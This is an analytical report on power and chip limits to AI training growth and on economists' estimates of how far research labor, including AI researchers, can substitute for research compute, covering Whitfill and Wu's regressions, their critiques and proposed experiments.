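
Developers can afford to have power plants built. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building and running gas plants to power H100s would add about 20 percent to the cost of the hardware. The figure would rise to about 40 percent by 2030, because the price of computation was falling faster than the energy used per computation.

Delays are a bigger problem. According to the same study, gas and solar plants took under two years to build, but transmission lines took about ten years and new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transformers could take another two years to arrive. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates lead times of one to two years for an ordinary data center and two to three years for a very large one or a power plant. A developer who needs more power within six months has few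 options besides running existing chips more efficiently.

Some companies avoid part of the wait by locating next to a power plant. Amazon, for example, signed a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus. Two utilities tried to limit the arrangement to 300 MW, arguing that it let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs.

The leading system in Pilz and colleagues' data, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts of power in March 2025. If power needs kept doubling every year, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. The researchers expected power to become the main constraint on growth, ahead of chips and money.

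Developers can ease a local power shortage by spreading a training run over several sites. In 2024, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 a single campus would have 1 to 5 GW for one run, and a network across the United States would have 2 to 45 GW. It expected the data connections between sites to be easier to provide than the power. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI's power. Inference is easy to spread over many sites, so moving it can free power for training.

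By October 2026, electricity shortages had not stopped the industry as a whole from growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If energy efficiency kept improving 1.34-fold a year, the electricity needed for each quarter's new chips grew almost 1.9-fold a year. Buyers would be unlikely to order so many chips if they expected most to sit idle. But sales figures include chips still waiting for electricity, so there could still be serious delays at particular sites.

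### Which input runs out first

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated how large a training run each of four inputs would allow by 2030.

| Limiting input | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time (latency) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

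Based on the tightest limit, the study concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible. Fourfold annual growth would also lead to runs of about that size. The study projected that power would run short first, followed by chips.

A run of that size is 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B's. The study assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit numbers would double the computation per joule, and that the run would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. A longer run uses the same total energy but draws less power, so time partly replaces power.

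Combining several uncertain limits lowers the estimate of the largest feasible run. If two independent limits each have an even chance of allowing a run of a given size, the chance that both allow it is one in four. The study assumed that the limits partly move together, since a company that invests heavily in chips will probably invest in power too, and this makes the reduction smaller.

Taking the tightest limit also treats any surplus of the other inputs as useless. In the study, a 5 GW campus has enough power for about 2 × 10^29 operations, while the median estimate for chips allows 9 × 10^29, or 4.5 times as many. Under the cube law, a developer with all those chips could run them at 61 percent of full speed and get 2.7 times as much computation from the campus as the study's power limit allows. The study understates the possible size of a run by this much only if the data center's total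 power use falls that steeply when its chips slow down. If most of the power use is fixed, the gain nearly disappears.

The forecast for chips has held up so far. The study projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and the speed of each new chip by 44 percent, so the computing power of each year's production would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The observed 2.5-fold growth is within that range.

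This is slower than the fourfold growth in training runs that the study was meant to project. Longer runs made up part of the difference in the past. Pilz and colleagues report that the duration of the largest runs grew 1.4-fold a year, but at that rate the largest runs would last 16 months by 2030. Epoch AI thought runs of more than a year unlikely, because developers would rather start again with better algorithms. Once runs stop getting longer, fourfold growth requires giving a larger share of all chips to a single run or getting more computation out of each chip.

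Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still describes continued growth in compute, data and energy as feasible, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Which of the two runs short first may depend on how early developers plan. According to the 2024 study, power is easier to expand than chip production given three to five years' notice, because the energy industry is less concentrated and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. New chip factories need highly specialized workers as well as large investments, and the packaging lines that finish AI chips were already used mostly for that purpose.

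## Estimating substitution between compute and research labor

If the supply of chips and power grows more slowly than laboratories would like, researchers will have to run fewer experiments than they want. Whether extra research labor can make up for this depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labor. Earlier discussions borrowed estimates of σ from manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate from data on AI companies and got two contradictory results. When the input is compute, σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. When the input is the number of large experiments, σ is about zero, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. In their model, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1.

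### From relative prices to σ

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that can easily use compute in place of researchers should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should have kept the ratio the same.

Let w be the cost of a researcher and r the price of a unit of research compute. Cost minimization makes w/r equal to MPL/MPK, which for the CES function is [(1 − a)/a] × (K/L)^(1/σ). Taking logarithms and solving for the input ratio gives

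ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln[a/(1 − a)]

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the laboratory doubles its compute per researcher, σ is 1.

However much research a laboratory decides to do, it should use the cheapest mix of compute and labor, so the estimate doesn't require a theory of how the laboratory divides its resources between research, training and customers. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI systems contributed no research labor before 2025, so L is the number of people. They consider this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

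Subtracting ln(w/r) from both sides turns the left-hand side into the logarithm of rK/wL, which is spending on compute relative to spending on salaries. Between two dates, therefore,

σ = 1 + ln S / ln P

where S is the factor by which compute spending grew relative to salaries, and P is the factor by which wages grew relative to the price of compute. If compute became cheaper and its share of the budget rose, σ is above 1. If it became more expensive and its share rose anyway, σ is below 1.

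### Data from four laboratories

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, one per firm per year, but these ranges add up to 25.

Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include operations and product staff. Including them doesn't distort the estimate if researchers have always made up the same fraction of employees. The best wage data come from financial statements, which give total staff costs for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the other firms and years, the study estimates salaries for mid-level research scientists from job postings, news reports and pay websites, and assumes that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay.

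The price of compute is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of operations it can perform in an hour. The researchers matched each firm to its cloud provider and to the chips it was probably using that year, which involved some guessing. For training compute, T, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for all the models a firm released in a year. If the firm released no major model, they reused the previous year's figure.

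They had no such series for research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they set research compute (K) to one third of training compute (T) for every firm in every year. They call K their coarsest variable.

### One dataset and two models

Estimates that use raw compute as the input assume that the compute each researcher needs does not depend on the size of the leading models. This assumption may be wrong because some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. Researchers may therefore need near-frontier experiments, which use a substantial fraction of the compute of the largest current training runs. As those runs grow, each such experiment takes more compute.

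Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second model in which K gives way to the number of near-frontier experiments

E = x × K/T

K/T is the number of full-size runs that the research compute could pay for. The factor x allows for extrapolation: if an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, x is 1,000. One experiment then costs r × T/x. Putting E and this price into the earlier equation and solving for K/L gives

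ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

The only change to the regression is the added variable ln T. Both regressions include a separate constant for each firm, so permanent differences between firms don't affect the estimate of σ. The table shows the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
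| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

When the researchers also allowed for errors in the data, the standard errors of the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case.

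Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, which overstates their consistency for raw compute. The estimate from 2020 onward is less than one standard error above 1, and the one with different compute prices is below 1, which would make compute and labor complements. The ceiling on how much unlimited labor could speed up research is also very sensitive to σ near 1, so an estimate of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10 leaves that ceiling highly uncertain.

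The two models can give opposite results for the same history, as a hypothetical laboratory shows. Over a decade, its staff grows tenfold, its training and research compute both grow a thousandfold, and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. One model uses compute per researcher, which has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is ln 100 / ln 10 = 2. The other uses near-frontier experiments per researcher. Each such experiment now takes a thousand times as much compute, which makes it a hundred times as expensive relative to a researcher. The laboratory runs the same number of these experiments with ten times the staff, so experiments per researcher have fallen tenfold, and σ is ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5.

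Spending on compute relative to salaries rose tenfold in both models. They differ only in whether what the laboratory was buying had become cheaper or more expensive.

### What the one-third assumption does

If K is always T/3, then E, the number of near-frontier experiments, is always x/3. With a fixed x, E is the same in every firm and every year, even though the experiments model is supposed to measure how easily labor replaces those experiments.

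Training compute also stands on both sides of the regression. Since ln(K/L) equals ln T − ln L − ln 3, one can move ln T to the right-hand side, which leaves

ln L = −σ ln(w/r) + σ ln T + constant

This is a regression of headcount on relative wages and training compute. An estimate of −0.10 means only that, for a given amount of training compute, a firm had about 0.1 percent more staff when wages were 1 percent higher relative to the price of compute. The regression contains no independent information about research compute. It explains 98 percent of the variation in K/L, but this is less impressive because one of the explanatory variables is three times K.

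σ appears twice in the rewritten equation, which allows a check. Headcount should rise with training compute and fall with relative wages, with the same elasticity, σ, in both cases. Whitfill and Wu do not force the two coefficients to match. They take σ from the one on relative wages and do not report the one on training compute. A rough calculation suggests that the unreported coefficient might give a different estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues cite headcount growth of two- to threefold a year at Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024, and growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the price of compute falls by 30 percent a year relative to wages, an experiment becomes 3.15 times as expensive relative to a researcher each year. With the number of experiments constant, σ is 0.60 if headcount doubles each year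 and 0.96 if it triples. Experiments and labor are still complements at these values, but σ is well above zero.

The raw-compute estimate of σ is probably too high, for a related reason. With K set to T/3, it measures how training compute per employee moved with relative prices. Laboratories had other reasons to train larger models, including the discovery that larger models perform better and the money investors offered after ChatGPT, but the regression attributes all the growth in training compute per employee to cheaper compute.

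An error in the ratio of research to training compute does not bias σ if the ratio is wrong by the same factor in every observation. If true research compute is ten times the estimate in every year, correcting it adds the same amount to each value of ln K, and the constant absorbs the difference. A ratio that changes over time can bias σ. The next table uses the invented laboratory again, whose training compute grew a thousandfold, and varies the growth of its research compute.

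| Growth in research compute | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 3 | 0 |

If research compute grew only a tenth as much as the one-third rule implies, both models give σ = 1 and no longer contradict each other. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for experiments could be badly wrong.

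### How laboratories divide their compute

The available evidence suggests that one third is much too low. According to Epoch AI, reports based on documents for investors put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research cost was spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research compute, for a total of $5 billion in research and development. It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced over roughly the same period, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost about $500 million.

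The other 90 percent went to experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. On this estimate, research used about nine times as much compute as final runs, instead of a third as much. The one-to-three ratio seems to reflect the labels in the accounts, which were "compute to train models" and "research compute amortization". Epoch AI notes that it is not entirely clear what this division means. Much of the compute labeled as training may have been used for experiments.

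The one-third rule also gives the wrong amount of research compute. Its estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is roughly 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $30 million to rent.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives similar estimates for two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending before going public.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
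|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3 percent | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6 percent | $3.40 |

The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding those models' final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of similar proportions for the OLMo 3 models.

These figures measure spending. Denain and Wu caution that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. If experiments get half as many operations per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's ratio falls from 9.4 to 4.7, which is still 14 times the assumed one third.

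The ratio's history matters more for the regressions than its level, but figures for a year or so around 2024 don't show that history. The ratio may not have been constant. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can copy what works and skip many experiments, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. If Denain and Wu are right, a company's ratio rises as it catches up, and a constant for each firm can't account for that rise.

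More recent figures show that compute budgets can shift quickly. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, up from at least 52 percent a year earlier. The filing does not separate experiments from final runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI coding assistants for its own staff grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Anyone who extends the regressions beyond 2024 will have to count such compute as research labor.

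The division also affects the share parameter a, which equals compute's share of research spending if the laboratory minimizes its costs. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. With $1 billion of research compute, a is 0.59. With $4.5 billion, Epoch AI's figure for everything except final runs, a is 0.87. At ρ = −0.2, raising a from 0.59 to 0.87 lowers the ceiling on research speed from 14 times the starting level to 2 times.

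### When prices and quantities move together

A regression of K/L on w/r estimates σ correctly only if no other factor affects both ratios. Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers becoming better at using compute. Laboratories may then pay them more and also give each of them more chips, so wages and compute per researcher rise together even if σ is low.

The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects the mix of inputs only through their relative price. Whitfill and Wu use the general wage level for skilled workers in the firm's location, arguing that local pay does not change how AI research works. The resulting estimates of the elasticity of substitution are 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for experiments, close to the original results.

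The instrument, local wages, may be weak. Its F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts the ratio of wages to compute prices, is 9.9 in the experiments model, just below the customary minimum of 10. In the raw-compute model the F-statistic is 125, but neither regression controls for the year, so anything that rose steadily over the decade would predict the ratio fairly well. Local wages could pass the test just because they rose while compute became cheaper.

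The regressions also assume that every year each laboratory had the mix of inputs it wanted at the prices in the data. But a fast-growing company can only train and supervise so many new employees at once. If this problem worsened in the years when compute became cheapest, staff numbers lagged behind, compute per researcher was temporarily high, and the raw-compute estimate of σ is too high. Delays in getting chips have the opposite effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and describes itself as consistently short of compute. Such a company would buy more chips at the going price if it could, so the price understates what another chip is worth to it.

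The price may be wrong because large buyers get discounts, some chips come through partnerships with investors, and researchers receive much of their pay in shares that are hard to value. The two economists accept that such costs could bias σ and suggest including the previous year's staff in the regression as a partial correction.

Another objection is that the budgets don't match what the inputs seem to be worth. A critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. These guesses imply output elasticities of 0.58 and 0.24, so a cost-minimizing laboratory should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The critic estimated the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that, and argued that a broken assumption is more likely than a σ as extreme as −0.10 or 2.58.

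The reply was that OpenAI's reported spending, $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, gives a ratio of 0.7, which shrinks the discrepancy to about 3.5-fold. Using Epoch AI's figure of $4.5 billion for research compute, it grows to 16-fold. Spending data does not settle which of two explanations is right: either laboratories buy far too much compute for research alone, perhaps because they expect to need it for customers or for AI researchers later, or the critic underestimates what compute contributes.

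### Why better price data would not be enough

Even perfect records of wages, compute prices, staff and research compute would not show why a firm changed its mix of inputs. It may have responded to prices, or new methods may have made one input more useful. "Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change" (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) shows that if technical change can favor either input by any amount, a single history of prices and quantities is consistent with any σ.

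Let b be the productivity of a unit of compute relative to that of a researcher. Counting both inputs in units of constant productivity adds one term to the regression equation:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln b + constant

Nobody observes b directly, so for any σ other than 1, we can choose a path of b that makes the equation fit exactly. In the invented laboratory, where K/L rose a hundredfold and w/r tenfold, these combinations of σ and change in b, among others, all fit the equation:

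| Assumed σ | Change in b that fits the data | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000-fold fall | Experiments have to grow with the largest models |
| 1.5 | 10-fold rise | Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper |
| 2 | None | Compute and researchers gained equally |

Both of Whitfill and Wu's models are special cases of this equation. The raw-compute model holds b constant. The experiments model makes b inversely proportional to training compute, so it fits the invented data with σ = 0.5 and a thousandfold fall in b. Whitfill and Wu have accepted a further objection to the raw-compute model, which corresponds to the row with σ = 1.5. Algorithmic progress lets a laboratory run the same experiment with less compute, so the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price. This effect cancels out in the experiments model if better algorithms help experiments and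 final runs equally and laboratories use the savings to train more capable models.

Whitfill and Wu offer a reason to doubt the raw-compute model, but it is not strong evidence with the data they have. If the model were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on relative prices, yet the coefficient falls from 2.58 to −0.10. However, their training compute variable is research compute multiplied by three. Any error in K/L that comes from compute is therefore also in that variable, and the coefficient can shift even if the raw-compute model is correct.

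Economists often get around the identification problem by assuming that b changes at a steady rate. That would not help much here, because the price of compute has also fallen fairly steadily, and the regression could hardly separate the two trends. Comparing firms within the same year would remove any technical change they had in common, but it would also remove most of the price variation, because compute became cheaper for all four laboratories at about the same time.

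### Experiments that could measure it

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still cited the 2025 estimates for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to research labor.

The most direct alternative is to vary the inputs on purpose. Ho and Whitfill proposed in 2025 that laboratories randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they improve the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues would randomize both labor and compute across teams. Random assignment would keep market prices and ten years of technical change from distorting the comparison.

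Such an experiment doesn't require extra chips, because cutting a team's compute to a tenth changes the ratio of compute to researchers as much as giving it ten times the researchers. With a = 1/2 and no penalty for working in parallel, this cut reduces the team's progress to 18 percent of normal if σ is 0.5, 32 percent if σ is 1 and 43 percent if σ is 2.

One such group is not enough to estimate σ. If λ, the exponent that captures duplicated work, is 0.5 instead of 1, a team with σ = 0.5 also keeps 43 percent of its progress, and the experimenter would mistake strong complements for substitutes. A second group with a tenth of both inputs would show which value of λ is right, because its progress would fall to 10 percent if λ is 1 and to 32 percent if λ is 0.5. A third group, with only its labor cut, would determine the share parameter.

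The main obstacle is noise. If teams with identical resources typically differ by a factor of two in what they achieve, then distinguishing σ = 0.5 from σ = 1 by the usual statistical standards would take about 25 teams in each group, and distinguishing σ = 1 from σ = 2 would take about 75. No laboratory will assign hundreds of human research teams to such an experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest using AI labor in the experiment as a cheaper substitute for human labor. An experimenter can run identical copies of an AI system and vary their number much more widely than the size of a human team. With a hundred times the labor and the same research compute, progress doubles if σ is 0.5, rises tenfold if σ is 1 and rises 30-fold if σ is 2, again assuming no penalty for working in parallel. The result would apply to the AI systems tested. Systems with poor judgment might waste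 experiments that a good researcher would use well, and later systems might need fewer experiments.

Surveys of research managers cost even less. Researchers could ask managers how much progress their teams would make with a tenth of their compute. Asking only about doubled inputs would reveal less, because the plausible answers lie close together. Many managers have probably dealt with a shortage of chips, though few with one as severe as a tenfold cut.

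None of these designs settles whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues list this as an open question, and Whitfill and Wu's two answers depend on it. Testing it requires varying the size of the model that the teams are trying to improve while keeping their labor and compute the same. If a target model that takes ten times the training compute slows the teams down as much as a tenfold cut in their research compute, the experiments model is right. If the larger target makes no difference, the raw-compute model is closer to the truth. As a related test, Ho and Whitfill recommend finding improvements in small training runs and seeing how well they carry over to large ones. They note that checking the result at the frontier requires the compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

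## Arguments about how strongly compute limits AI research

Whitfill and Wu's data suggest that research compute and research labor are strong substitutes in one model and strict complements in the other, so the debate over their elasticity of substitution (σ) rests largely on analogy, history and researchers' guesses. Few people deny that compute limits research to some degree, but they disagree about whether a huge supply of AI researchers, working with today's chips, would speed up progress threefold, thirtyfold or several hundredfold.

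### Why ideas need experiments

Tom Davidson sets out the skeptical case that AI research on a fixed stock of chips would slow down however many researchers there were, though he spends most of his note for Forethought arguing against it. On this view, nobody can reliably work out on paper whether a change to a training method will help, so researchers have to use compute to train models with and without it. Careful planning gets more out of each experiment, but only until every experiment is well chosen and free of bugs. As the easy ideas run out, each further improvement takes more tests.

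Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. But the number of AI researchers also grew over those years, so software might have improved as quickly even if hardware had improved more slowly.

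Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written from a practitioner's view, describes research as messy work that relies on looking through data, building intuition and occasionally gambling on a large run. It also says the leading laboratories have too little compute to let AI researchers experiment freely with billions of dollars' worth of it. It proposed that a fall in the share of compute going to research rather than to customers would be an early sign that it was right. At Anthropic, the share for training, research and internal use has risen instead.

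### A number from manufacturing

In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research and looked to the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. It gave the example of 0.7, from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. Epoch AI argued that at that value, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up progress by improving algorithms on fixed hardware, would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

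A σ of 0.7 corresponds to ρ = −0.43, so if the share parameter a is one half, unlimited labor can make research at most 5 times as fast. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets about 6. He could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, since the ceiling limits the speed of progress rather than the total improvement. A possible reconstruction is that 1 percent more labor initially adds 0.5 percent to the speed of research, but only 0.27 percent once labor has grown tenfold. If ideas also get harder to find, the extra labor soon no longer offsets this, and progress stops accelerating.

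Oberfield and Raval measured how easily American manufacturing as a whole substitutes between capital (machines and buildings) and labor. Their figure of 0.7 combines two responses to higher wages. Each plant changes its own mix of capital and labor, and production shifts toward plants that need fewer workers. Substitution within a single plant is therefore below 0.7. A single laboratory can't shift its work to other plants, so the within-plant figure is the closer comparison, and it would give an even lower ceiling.

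There are also reasons to expect a higher ceiling. Researchers who are short of chips can shrink an experiment or stop it as soon as it looks unpromising. Davidson points out that a washing machine factory has no obvious way to do the same, and much less to gain from improving every part of its process. He had also heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, so even if the analogy with the wider economy holds, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to 100.

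### What the manufacturing estimate leaves out

Davidson argues that such estimates deserve little weight because they often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Over a twofold range, even a CES function with σ = 0.7 is hard to distinguish from Cobb–Douglas.

That doesn't make a high σ more likely, because the CES formula could also overstate how easily research labor can replace compute. If every useful experiment needs some minimum amount of compute, σ falls toward zero once researchers have cut each experiment to that minimum.

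The manufacturing estimates also measure labor by the number of workers, without adjusting for their skill or speed. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, even though the number of researchers stays the same. At ρ = −0.2, a sixfold speedup requires a hundred times the labor, so one top researcher would have to be worth a hundred median ones.

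A skeptic can answer that talent and speed are still forms of labor, and that the ceiling applies to any amount of labor. Better researchers can raise the ceiling only by learning more from the same compute. If they learn twice as much from each operation, they have in effect doubled the laboratory's compute, which doubles the ceiling. The disagreement is then about how much more researchers with good judgment can learn from a fixed number of chips.

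*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. Suppose one in ten of the ideas that a laboratory tests works. If better predictions raise that to one in five, the laboratory gets as many successes from half the compute. Perfect predictions would save 90 percent of the original compute, and any further savings would have to come from using less compute per experiment.

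Davidson also relies on Jones's argument that substitution is easier in the long run, and adds an extreme case that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt. With unlimited AI researchers, one could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment on a computer. Davidson knows this is impractical and uses it only to show that labor could replace compute in principle. But AI researchers also run on chips. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 billion operations to write one token. Even if it needed only one token to do one multiplication, doing the experiment mentally would take about 200 billion times as much compute as running it. This substitution therefore wouldn't help a laboratory whose total compute is fixed.

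Some kinds of research may need few large experiments. Davidson mentions scaffolding (the software that gives a finished model tools and organizes its work) and repeated cycles of training new models on the output of earlier ones. He argues that the CES formula wrongly treats research as only as strong as its weakest link, because only one of several routes to superintelligence needs to avoid the shortage of compute.

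Research that needs little compute could speed up AI progress a lot even if it now contributes only a small share. Suppose it supplies a tenth of all progress and becomes a hundred times as fast, while everything else becomes only five times as fast. Overall progress is then 14.5 times as fast. To sustain that rate, research that needs little compute would have to produce ten times as much progress each year as the whole field now makes, and nobody knows whether enough improvements to scaffolding and training data remain to be found. Both also take some compute, because the laboratory has to generate the data and test whether the changes helped.

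### From a maximum speed to a value of ρ

Davidson derives his own range for ρ from how fast he thinks research could go if a laboratory suddenly had unlimited, extremely capable AI researchers but no new chips. They could optimize all its software, design better experiments, run smaller ones and come up with better ideas. He finds it implausible that progress would be less than 10 times as fast, and somewhat implausible that it would be less than 30 times as fast. With a = 1/2, those speeds correspond to ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

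The range is a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson says that a skeptic could simply accept a lower maximum speed. It also depends on a. Because the ceiling is a^(1/ρ), a given ceiling implies

ρ = ln a / ln(ceiling)

For a ceiling of 30, this gives a ρ of −0.20 if a is one half, −0.32 if a is one third, and −0.04 if a is 0.87, Epoch AI's estimate of compute's share of OpenAI's research spending. Two people who agree about the maximum speed can therefore disagree about ρ if they use different values of a.

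Davidson's range still allows for limits from 32-fold to none. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

Some researchers at the laboratories have made similar guesses. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each employee, so that research labor rose 900-fold while the laboratory's other compute kept growing as before. The second column converts answers such as "ten years of progress in four" into speeds.

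| Researcher | Overall pace, as a multiple of normal | Gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 3.3 | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 15 to 20 percent |

In a CES function with a = 1/2 and no penalty for working in parallel, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labor implies σ = 0.5, and a twentyfold speedup implies σ = 0.93. A σ of 0.7 would give a speedup of 4.5 times, and the lower end of Davidson's range would give about 10 times. Four of the five researchers therefore gave answers at or below what his range implies. These low answers are more notable because the interviewers thought their sample was most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress.

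Taking these answers at face value, however, probably understates σ. A workforce 900 times as large would duplicate some of its work, which would lower the speedup even if compute were plentiful. The question also covered AI capabilities as a whole, which improve partly because training runs grow. Extra researchers wouldn't make the chips for larger runs arrive sooner, so algorithmic progress alone would speed up by more than the researchers' figures. Most of the five researchers also said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, which is partly a shortage of time rather than chips.

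*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI systems will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding, uses an even wider range. With unlimited coding labor, research would run 2 to 201 times as fast as it does now (90 percent interval). If a is one half and compute alone sets the limit, this interval implies a σ between 0.5 and 0.88. But coding is only part of research, so the low end might reflect a shortage of good ideas rather than of compute.

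The interviews covered adding labor but not removing compute. Engineers and managers have more experience of losing access to chips than of gaining 900 colleagues each, so they might answer questions about removing compute more reliably.

### Eight orders of magnitude of compute

A commenter on Davidson's note used the field's history to argue against the view that compute and research labor are strong complements. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on leading AI systems grew by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, more of one should by now be almost useless without more of the other, yet laboratories still want more of both.

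The CES function shows how strong this objection is. The ratio of compute's output elasticity to labor's is [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ. The table assumes that both elasticities are 0.5 today and shows what labor's must have been in 2012, depending on how much compute per researcher has grown since.

| ρ | σ | Labor's elasticity in 2012 if K/L has grown 10,000-fold | Labor's elasticity in 2012 if K/L has grown 100,000-fold |
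|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At ρ = −0.4, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 2 percent. This is hard to believe, because three researchers built AlexNet, the image recognition system that started the deep learning boom, that year. If the elasticities are instead assumed to be equal in 2012, compute's elasticity would now be about 0.02, which is also hard to believe because laboratories spend more on compute than on salaries. Davidson found this objection persuasive against the simple model with raw compute and became more confident that ρ in that model is above −0.2.

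One reply is that compute also became much cheaper relative to wages, so some rise in compute per researcher is expected. But if compute became 30 percent cheaper each year relative to wages, it was about a hundred times cheaper after 13 years, and with σ at 0.7, compute per researcher would have grown only 25-fold. A 10,000-fold increase implies σ = 2. Prices also do not affect the table, which depends only on quantities.

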